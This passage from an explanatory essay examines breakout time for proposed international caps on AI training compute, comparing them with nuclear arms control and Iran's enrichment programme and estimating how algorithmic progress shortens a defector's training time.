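# Breakout Time and the Stability of Agreements to Cap AI

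## Breakout time, latency and AI caps

An agreement to cap AI limits how much computing power its members may use to build AI systems, how capable those systems may become, or how fast either may rise. Breakout time is how long a member that breaks the cap would need to gain a decisive lead, an advantage so large that the others can no longer catch up or protect their vital interests. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state needs to make enough material for one bomb. Anyone who designs an AI cap has to explain why members would keep the agreement if a country can go from compliance to a decisive lead faster than others can notice and act.

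A member has a reason to cheat if it could win outright by doing so. It also has a reason to cheat first if it expects its rival to cheat, even if it would much rather the cap held. A long breakout time weakens both reasons, because other members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or restart their own programmes before the cheat's lead became decisive.

No such agreement is in force, so much of the discussion is about proposals, two of which are unusually detailed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United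 States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, by forbidding large training runs, inspecting AI chips and restricting some research. The other proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

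### From compliance to a decisive lead

Breakout time runs from the start of a breach, whether or not anyone has noticed it, to the point the agreement exists to prevent. For a bomb, physics fixes that point fairly well. For AI, the point is a decisive lead over rivals, which is much vaguer because it depends on how quickly the others could follow and on what a better AI system would do for an army or an economy. Any estimate of AI breakout time therefore includes a judgement about what counts as decisive, and two analysts with the same data on chips can reach quite different answers.

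Latency is the ability to quickly build a forbidden capability that one has not yet built. A country with large data centres, experienced researchers and the code for a suspended training run has high latency even if it complies fully with a cap. More latency means a shorter breakout time. Negotiators could hardly eliminate latency, because the chips and skills behind ordinary commercial AI would also be useful for breaching a cap.

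In an open breakout, a member stops complying in plain sight, for example by expelling inspectors and using its declared data centres for a forbidden training run. It can use everything it owns, but its rivals know on the first day. A covert breakout relies on hidden chips and secret staff. It is usually slower and has fewer resources, but rivals may learn of it late or never. The same country therefore has two breakout times, and the longer one is not always safer for its rivals. If an open breakout takes six months, rivals have six months to act. If a covert one takes eighteen months and rivals discover it after fifteen, they have three months to act.

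A member can also leave lawfully. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, a state that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice, and the treaty's governing bodies may use that year to make sure the state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. This helps when a government has changed its mind about the treaty, but a government in a hurry would have little reason to wait out the year.

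### The basic condition

Two delays separate a breach from an effective response. Detection delay is the time from the start of the breach to a finding that other members believe. A satellite image that convinces one intelligence agency does not end this delay if the governments that have to act still doubt it. Response delay is the time from that finding to a response that takes effect, including the time needed for the political decision. If a government announces sanctions two months after the finding and they begin to hurt four months later, the response delay is six months. Procedure also adds to the response delay. The MIRI draft gives a member five days to answer a formal inquiry, which is short by diplomatic standards.

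For the threat of a response to protect a cap, the two delays together must be shorter than the breakout time:

detection delay + response delay < breakout time

The same condition can take a form that is more useful to inspectors. Subtract the response delay from the breakout time and the result is the response window, the period within which they must detect a breach for the response to work:

response window = breakout time − response delay

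In a hypothetical case, breakout takes 12 months, detection takes 4 and response takes 5. The response takes effect in month 9, with 3 months to spare, and the response window (breakout time minus response time) is 7 months. If better algorithms halve the breakout time to 6 months and nothing else changes, the window shrinks to 1 month and the response arrives 3 months too late. Inspectors would have to become more than four times as fast to compensate. If breakout took less than 5 months, even instant detection would come too late, because the response alone would take longer than the breakout. In an open breakout, detection delay is close to zero, so the outcome depends on how fast the others can respond.

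Meeting the condition does not guarantee that a cap will hold. A response can come in time and still fail, as sanctions might against a country that already has all the chips it needs. A would-be cheat may also doubt that anyone will respond. Nobody knows the three quantities exactly, either. A covert project could take more or less time to detect than expected, so a cap that looks safe for the average detection delay could still fail against a cheat who is careful or lucky.

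### Counting compute

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numerical weights to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It appeals to treaty designers because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because it requires hardware that governments can find. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which have a narrow supply chain. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The size of the final training run understates the compute a breakout would take, because a developer also needs compute for the experiments that precede the run and for operating the finished model.

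The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Here it measures the total number of operations, not operations per second. 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25, and about 30 models had done so by 2025. The MIRI draft would forbid any new training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than leading developers were already using when the draft came out.

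Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip with roughly 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Inspectors can use the unit to add up different chips, so a newer chip that is three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of that size. Multiplying capacity by time gives the total number of operations performed, measured in FLOP. An H100 can perform around 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might get 40% of that, so a thousand H100s would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP.

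Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. When it doubles, a job that took a thousand chips a month takes two weeks, or five hundred chips. A fixed ceiling in FLOP therefore allows more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues expect a model trained at their threshold in some future year to be more capable, potentially much more, than one trained at the same scale in 2025. People disagree about how far this can go. In the discussion beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader thought researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or compute, which would make a small laboratory much less likely to find such a method. A third asked what would keep a US-Chinese deal stable if both governments had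 such a method and each could run it without the other's knowledge. Nobody in the exchange had data to settle the disagreement, but the question about stability is the right one to ask, because breakout time in that situation would be very short and detection close to impossible.

### What a cap can limit

The word "cap" covers at least four different ceilings, and they do different things to breakout time.

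A cap on the size of a single training run is the easiest to write down. Members agree on a number of FLOP, and inspectors check that no run exceeds it. By itself, this cap barely changes latency, because a member can still own a million chips, use them all to serve customers, and switch them to a larger training run on the day it decides to break the cap.

Limiting the total stock of chips targets latency directly, because a member that wants to break out must first make, buy or hide more hardware. It also leaves everyone with less computing power for ordinary use. The MIRI draft's central limits are on training runs, but it would also control the stock by requiring members to report existing chips, move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities and let inspectors track new production. One participant in the Plan A discussion, who had worked on the project, would go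 further and rely mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve. This person guessed that in many circumstances these restrictions alone would gain 15 to 30 years, but showed no calculation.

A cap on the capability of systems comes closest to limiting what people fear. The first article of the MIRI draft, which prohibits developing or deploying superintelligence, is a cap of this type. Such a cap is hard to apply because developers cannot predict a model's abilities from its design, so a test can find a forbidden capability only after somebody has trained the model that has it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous levels, so they set their compute thresholds low. Their scheme uses the FLOP limit as a proxy for a capability limit, and a technical body tests new models so that it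 can adjust the threshold when compute no longer tracks capability.

Finally, members can limit the pace of progress by letting the cap rise on an agreed schedule. Plan A fits best here, because under it superintelligence still arrives, but later. A pace limit is probably more acceptable to governments that want the benefits of AI. However, breakout time can shrink even while every member complies. The permitted systems improve each year, and if they also get better at AI research, a member that breaks the cap starts from a stronger position than it would have the year before.

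The MIRI draft combines several of these ceilings and adds restrictions on research into more efficient training and chips. Those restrictions are not caps in the sense used here, but without something like them, a fixed limit on FLOP or chips would allow increasingly capable AI as efficiency improved.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not agreed to any of this. The most prominent request for them to prepare came from employees of leading AI companies. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They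 did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman scaled back his company's development, according to *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026). Each company made its own decision, and no treaty stops either from speeding up again.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue about AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their September summit in Washington, they formalized it as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and agreed on a channel through which each side can alert the other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI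 tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, because both countries see AI as a main field of economic and military competition.

The November summit in Shenzhen did not change that. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened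 China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

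As of early December 2026, no binding cap exists on training runs, chips, capability or pace, and neither government has announced negotiations on one. Their existing arrangements resemble the early steps on the path MIRI sketches towards its treaty, where secure channels between senior officials come well before any limit. The two countries would also disclose the hardware and capabilities of their most important AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. Neither measure was among the results announced in Washington or Shenzhen. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

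## How nuclear breakout time is calculated and used

People have worried about warning time since the start of nuclear arms control. In March 1946, a US State Department committee under Dean Acheson published a report by a panel of consultants, which was led by David Lilienthal and included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and operate every plant that could make bomb material, because they did not trust a system in which countries ran their own nuclear plants while inspectors looked for cheating.

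The consultants did not expect the authority to be able to defend a plant against its host country, so they relied on warning. A government that seized a plant would reveal its intentions and would still need time to make bombs. The scheme depended on both, because other countries had to know about the seizure and have time to act, alone or together. The consultants also wanted to spread the plants among nations, so that one country's seizure would not put it ahead of the others.

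Warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued this in *After Detection—What?* (1961), when much of the arms control debate was about whether instruments and inspectors could detect a violation. Iklé thought a government tempted to cheat would also consider what would happen once others found out. If it expected little more than protests, even excellent detection would not deter it. Germany had rearmed between the world wars in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew but did little. If nobody responds to a violation of an AI cap, the response delay in the cap's basic condition is infinite, and no breakout time is long enough.

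### Calculating the time to one bomb's worth

The modern calculation is best known from the dispute over Iran. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5%, and a weapon typically contains about 90%. Iran enriches with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate the two isotopes. One centrifuge achieves little separation, so engineers connect many in groups called cascades.

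A breakout estimate starts with the amount of material needed for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities for the United Nations, counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. This convention is approximate, since a skilled designer could use somewhat less and a beginner might waste some.

Analysts measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The formula compares what comes out of the centrifuges with what goes in:

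SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, t and f are their shares of uranium-235. Suppose the starting material is 19.75% uranium-235, the product is 90% and the waste is 0.4%. Each kilogram of product then takes 4.63 kilograms of starting material and leaves 3.63 kilograms of waste. The formula gives 1.76 + 19.87 − 3.93, or 17.7 SWU.

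Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a US think tank, published this figure and the equivalents for two lower starting levels, using a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. He then assumed a plant that could do 6,000 SWU a year. The table below uses the same formula to extend his example to a whole bomb's worth and to uranium already enriched to 60%.

| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one bomb's worth | Time at 6,000 SWU a year |
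|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 170.4 | about 4,730 | 9.5 months |
| 3.67% | 63.3 | about 1,760 | 3.5 months |
| 19.75% | 17.7 | about 490 | 1 month |
| 60% | 4.4 | about 120 | 1 week |

Most of the work of enriching uranium is in the early steps, even though the percentages are still low. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. If none of the uranium-235 were lost, reaching 3.67% would mean removing about 809 of the uranium-238 atoms, and by 20% only about 28 of them would be left. Going from 20% to 90% would mean removing about 27 more. A stock of partly enriched uranium is therefore "stored enrichment work", a phrase the Foreign Policy Research Institute, another US think tank, took from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. An AI model trained right up to an agreed limit might be similar, if a cheat could continue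 training it instead of starting again.

The other input is the number of centrifuges and how well they perform. Iran's oldest model, the IR-1, does about 1 SWU a year, so Henderson's plant would need around 6,000 of them. Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* puts the newer IR-2m at about 3.6 SWU a year, so 1,700 would be enough. Better machines shorten breakout time just as more machines do, and they fit into a smaller building.

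Real plants are slower than the formula implies because machines break and operators need time to rearrange cascades for higher enrichment. Albright and Burkhard therefore correct the ideal figures with computer simulations of Iranian cascades, which generally makes their estimates much longer. They describe the result as a realistic minimum, meaning a credible worst case rather than a forecast.

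### The one-year standard

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), for ten years Iran could enrich uranium with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, and for fifteen years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. That stock held only about a quarter of the uranium needed for one bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium.

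Before the deal, estimates of Iran's breakout time were around two to three months. The new limits raised the minimum to one year for at least a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). That figure depended on Iran not reinstalling its stored IR-2m centrifuges during a breakout, an assumption that officials rarely discussed in public. Albright and Burkhard calculated 12.4 months if Iran reinstalled only its old IR-1s, but seven to eight months if it also reinstalled 1,000 IR-2ms. They considered the shorter case more likely, and in 2019 Iran did bring back some of its IR-2ms soon after it began to breach the deal.

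Jon Wolfsthal, a member of President Obama's National Security Council staff, later explained that the year was meant to allow time for an international response. The April 2026 version of the Congressional Research Service report quotes him and a State Department official who recalled that the timeline also helped in "selling it politically".

The most detailed account of how that time might be spent is in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, which Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, wrote shortly before the deal. He divided the time into detection time and action time. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, the IAEA would notice within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran tried to hide it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. The first results would take at least two months,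 and a second round to confirm them would take another month. Heinonen thought this would leave governments only three or four months to act, which he called extremely short. Iran could use up more time by disputing what counted as a violation, or "creep out" by exceeding a limit a little at a time.

The IAEA applies similar reasoning to its routine work. Its timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of material, with stricter goals for material that a state could turn into a weapon quickly. The goal is one month for highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium.

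The JCPOA's one-year breakout time was temporary. Limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks were due to start expiring in January 2026, and Obama said that breakout time would be almost zero by years 13 to 15 of the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal* gave slightly longer estimates of about ten weeks from year 13 and under three weeks in year 16, assuming no violations. It put the danger threshold at about four weeks because the deal's procedure for settling disputes took 30 days. Breakout time under an AI cap could shrink in the same way if the cap rises on a schedule.

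### From a year to a week

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, before the schedule had run that far, and from July 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. Albright and Burkhard put breakout time at 3.8 months in February 2020. By March 2022, a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week", according to the Congressional Research Service. Iran had installed more and better centrifuges, but much of the fall came from its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, the starting point in the last row of the table. Inspectors who checked such material once a month could have arrived after a breakout was over.

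A return to the deal would not have restored the full one-year breakout time. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that Iran had learned too much from running advanced centrifuges, and it could not give up that experience the way it could give up machines and uranium. This matters for AI because much of what shortens a breakout there is knowledge of how to train models efficiently.

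In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day war, and they attacked Iran again starting on February 28, 2026. The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but probably did not destroy the uranium. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Making enough 90% uranium for one bomb takes about 42 kilograms of 60% material, so the stockpile is enough for ten bombs, the same number that the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has given.

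Much of this stock probably lies in tunnels at Isfahan. The Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, saw no evidence that Iran was trying to dig it up before the attacks of February 2026. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies believe Iranians can still reach the stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

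American and Iranian officials have both said that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but inspectors cannot check this. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it declared the day before the 2025 war began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to a confidential IAEA document described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Any figure for Iran's breakout time in late 2026 therefore depends on guesses about how many working centrifuges Iran has left and whether it can get at the uranium.

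### Disputes over the measure

Breakout time covers only the time needed to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, though people often mistake it for the time needed to build one. After enrichment, Iran would have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape a core and fit it with explosives that compress it evenly. Before the strikes of June 2025, US intelligence thought a finished weapon would take three to six months, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The Defense Intelligence Agency's breakout estimate for the same programme, at about the same time, was "less than one week". After the strikes, the estimate for a finished weapon rose to between nine months and a year, and as of May 2026 the second war had not changed it.

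A single bomb might have little value as a deterrent. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argued in 2015 that Iran would need to test a design before anyone believed it worked, and the test would use up its only bomb. A government that wanted a deterrent would therefore need material for at least two or three bombs. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) warns that a very short breakout time can make the danger look more immediate than it is and be used to justify military strikes.

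Defenders of the measure reply that enrichment is the stage outsiders can see. Albright and Burkhard expect the later work to happen at secret sites, perhaps undetected until a test, so the practical strategy is to stop a country from getting the material. This is a good reason to build inspections around uranium, but it does not justify telling the public that a country is a week away from a bomb.

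Breakout time measures a country's capability, which may have little to do with its intentions. Iran stayed within about a week of a bomb's worth of material from 2022 until the strikes of 2025. The U.S. Institute of Peace's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* reports that, as of September 2024, US intelligence still judged that Iran was not building a weapon, though it was better placed to do so. The Arms Control Association had made the same distinction in 2020, when breakout time was falling and Iran was announcing its breaches in advance to put pressure on the other parties. It concluded that limits should come with efforts to change what Iran's leaders saw as worthwhile. The usual reply is that breakout time still matters because leaders can change their minds in a day, whereas rebuilding a safety margin takes months or years. Both points seem right. Breakout time indicates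 how much damage a change of mind could do, but judging how likely that change is requires other evidence.

The criticism most relevant to AI is that the one-year figure assumed Iran would use plants inspectors already knew about, although the US government had long thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Heinonen noted that intelligence agencies had missed the Soviet centrifuge programme for years and had been slow to find those of Iraq and Libya. Albright and Burkhard estimated that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in only 3.1 months if Iran could supply it with low-enriched uranium from elsewhere.

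Limits on known facilities also help against hidden ones. To make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in the same time, a secret plant starting with uranium enriched to 60% needs only about a fortieth as many centrifuges as one starting with natural uranium. If stocks are kept small and poorly enriched, a secret plant has to be larger, which makes it easier to find. The JCPOA also gave inspectors access to undeclared sites, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* describes as essential for detecting a covert effort. Breakout estimates for declared plants cannot include the chance that such inspections fail.

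The Foreign Policy Research Institute questioned whether a longer breakout time is desirable. It argued that a few weeks are enough if the response will be an air strike, and that a government that expects immediate bombing may be easier to deter than one that expects a year of diplomacy. David Albright, the former weapons inspector who co-wrote the estimates above, had given the standard argument for more time, that a short breakout time leaves military force as the only option. Events in 2025 fit his view better. Iran's breakout time was less than a week, and Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants without waiting for a breakout to begin, while the public US assessment was still that Iran was not building a weapon.

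## How much compute a breakout needs, and why the amount falls

For AI, the counterpart of the uranium calculation is a single division. A breakout needs a certain amount of training compute, and the defector's chips supply a certain amount each day:

training time = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per day

A defector's cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% utilization, would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP per day. It would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger cluster.

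| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 7.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the world held about 15.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research group that tracks AI trends. A government that broke out openly could probably pool a million of these. Developers can also train faster by using less precise numbers. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain about 3 × 10^20 operations a second, more than seven times the speed of the example cluster. At that speed, the site would reach 10^28 FLOP in about 13 months.

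### Where the uranium comparison fails

The IAEA has a figure for how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous AI system. A training run that passed 10^24 FLOP in seven hours would breach the MIRI draft, but the resulting model would be weaker than many already in use, so this would not be a breakout in any useful sense. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it gave xAI no decisive lead. With the methods of the time, a dangerous system would therefore probably have needed more compute than Grok 4, but the amount could have been twice as much or a thousand times as much.

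Starting from a partly trained model also saves a cheat less work than starting from partly enriched uranium, because the early steps of enrichment take most of the effort. If danger begins at 10^28 FLOP, a model trained right up to a limit of 10^24 has used only one ten-thousandth of the compute needed, so a cheat who continued training it would save almost nothing. Under a limit of 10^27, the cheat would start with a tenth of the work done. This is a reason to set a low limit regardless of how dangerous the permitted models are.

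Chips are also easier to divert than centrifuges, because a company can move them from serving customers to training a new model largely by changing the software. Customers would notice the loss of service, so such a diversion suits an open breakout better than a covert one.

The last difference is that anyone who holds a trained model can copy it, whereas a bomb's worth of uranium makes only one bomb. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. Training also leaves many copies behind, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save them at intervals. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. A response after training ends may therefore come too late,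 even if it destroys the data centre, and someone who steals the weights needs no training time.

### A worked example

The dangerous amount of compute is uncertain, so any estimate of training time has to assume one. Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins at 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms, which is 20 times the largest known run. The compute used by the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, developers without a cap would reach 10^28 FLOP in about two years. Under a cap, a defector with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 7.9 years, which is long enough for almost any response.

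If everybody complies for three years and nobody adds a chip, researchers can still reduce the compute a breakout needs by finding better algorithms. If the requirement halves every 8 months, it falls over those three years by a factor of about 23, to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the same cluster needs about 128 days. If the requirement halves only every 24 months, it falls by a factor of 2.8, and the cluster still needs about 2.8 years.

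The earlier hypothetical case had a response delay of five months. If the training run takes 128 days, the response would come after the run ended, even if inspectors detected the breach on the first day. If the run takes 2.8 years, inspectors would have more than two years to detect the breach in time for the response. The two training times differ only because of the pace of algorithmic progress.

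### How fast algorithms improve

The eight-month figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period. The study is best read as a record of past progress, because it covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and leaves out the later training that has produced much of the recent progress. It also treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time. Anson Ho, the lead author, discusses this weakness in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and grants that the true growth rate of efficiency might be as much as nine times slower.

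Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one by one, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Other innovations, which they took from the literature, added less than another factor of 10. This left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

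Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an earlier design, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They extrapolated a gap of about 350-fold at 2023 levels of compute. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data also helped mainly in large runs. With both effects included, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. These two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Developers working at around 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold in efficiency in a decade, less than they gained from better hardware.

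But the evidence for large models is limited. Epoch AI notes that the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP. The 3,360-fold figure applies to runs more than 10,000 times that size, and the pattern could change between those scales.

Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, tracked the least compute with which any model from 2023 to 2025 had reached each of several capability levels. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher expected a fall of perhaps 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Ho's own best guess in February 2026 was 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

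These figures may overstate what a defector would gain. Developers can tune models to the benchmarks that measure capability. Ho also thinks better data accounts for much of the improvement, and one source of better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation greatly helps a country catch up with an existing model, but it helps much less in building a model stronger than any in existence, which a decisive lead would probably require.

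The most recent estimate is lower again. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four sources and estimated that the compute needed falls about 2.5-fold a year, halving every nine months, with a plausible range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The most heavily weighted source inferred the compute needed to run a model from the prices of open models that reached a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, so it is an imperfect guide to training. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates disagree by an order of magnitude.

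The table applies each central estimate to the worked example, with 100,000 H100-equivalents and an initial requirement of 10^28 FLOP.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Halving time | Training time after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow case in the example | 1.4-fold | 24 months | 2.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 10 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 6 months |
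| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 3 days |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 9 hours |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because Scher's figure was for a single year and both estimates come from a period of rapid investment that a cap would interrupt. But even the cautious estimates differ enough to matter. After three years, training would take ten months at a rate of 2.1-fold a year and four months at 2.8-fold.

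### Whether progress would continue under a cap

All these estimates come from years when developers were also training ever larger models. If most gains appear only at large scale, a ban on large training runs should slow algorithmic progress too.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a rough estimate of this effect using an earlier version of the Gundlach results. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, while compute was growing. If compute had been fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, with nearly all of that gain coming from a single invention, the Transformer. In the worked example, if the compute needed halved every 13 months, the defector would need about 14 months to break out after three years, instead of 128 days. Forethought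 concludes that a hard cap on training runs would probably work better than MIRI assumed when it based its draft on a 3-fold annual fall. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important invention may look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers who cannot run large ones might overlook it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the same history, in which researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because large scale was what they had. Under a cap, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. The field has never had a long period of fixed compute, which could settle the question. Epoch AI also observed that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.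 A limit on FLOP would not stop people from improving their data.

Scale-dependent gains further complicate breakout time, because the cap would hold them back only for members that comply. Forethought gives a hypothetical algorithm that triples efficiency today but improves it a hundredfold with far more compute. Inspectors who measured progress in permitted runs would see the threefold gain, while a defector with a large cluster would get the hundredfold one. But the defector would not know in advance which of many modest improvements would behave this way, and testing several at full scale would take time.

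A cap that rises on a schedule is more exposed to this problem. Plan A would let the largest runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 FLOP in 2035 while holding back algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that members could do both, since larger runs make it easier to notice algorithmic improvements whose benefits depend on scale. For example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

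### Better chips and scattered sites

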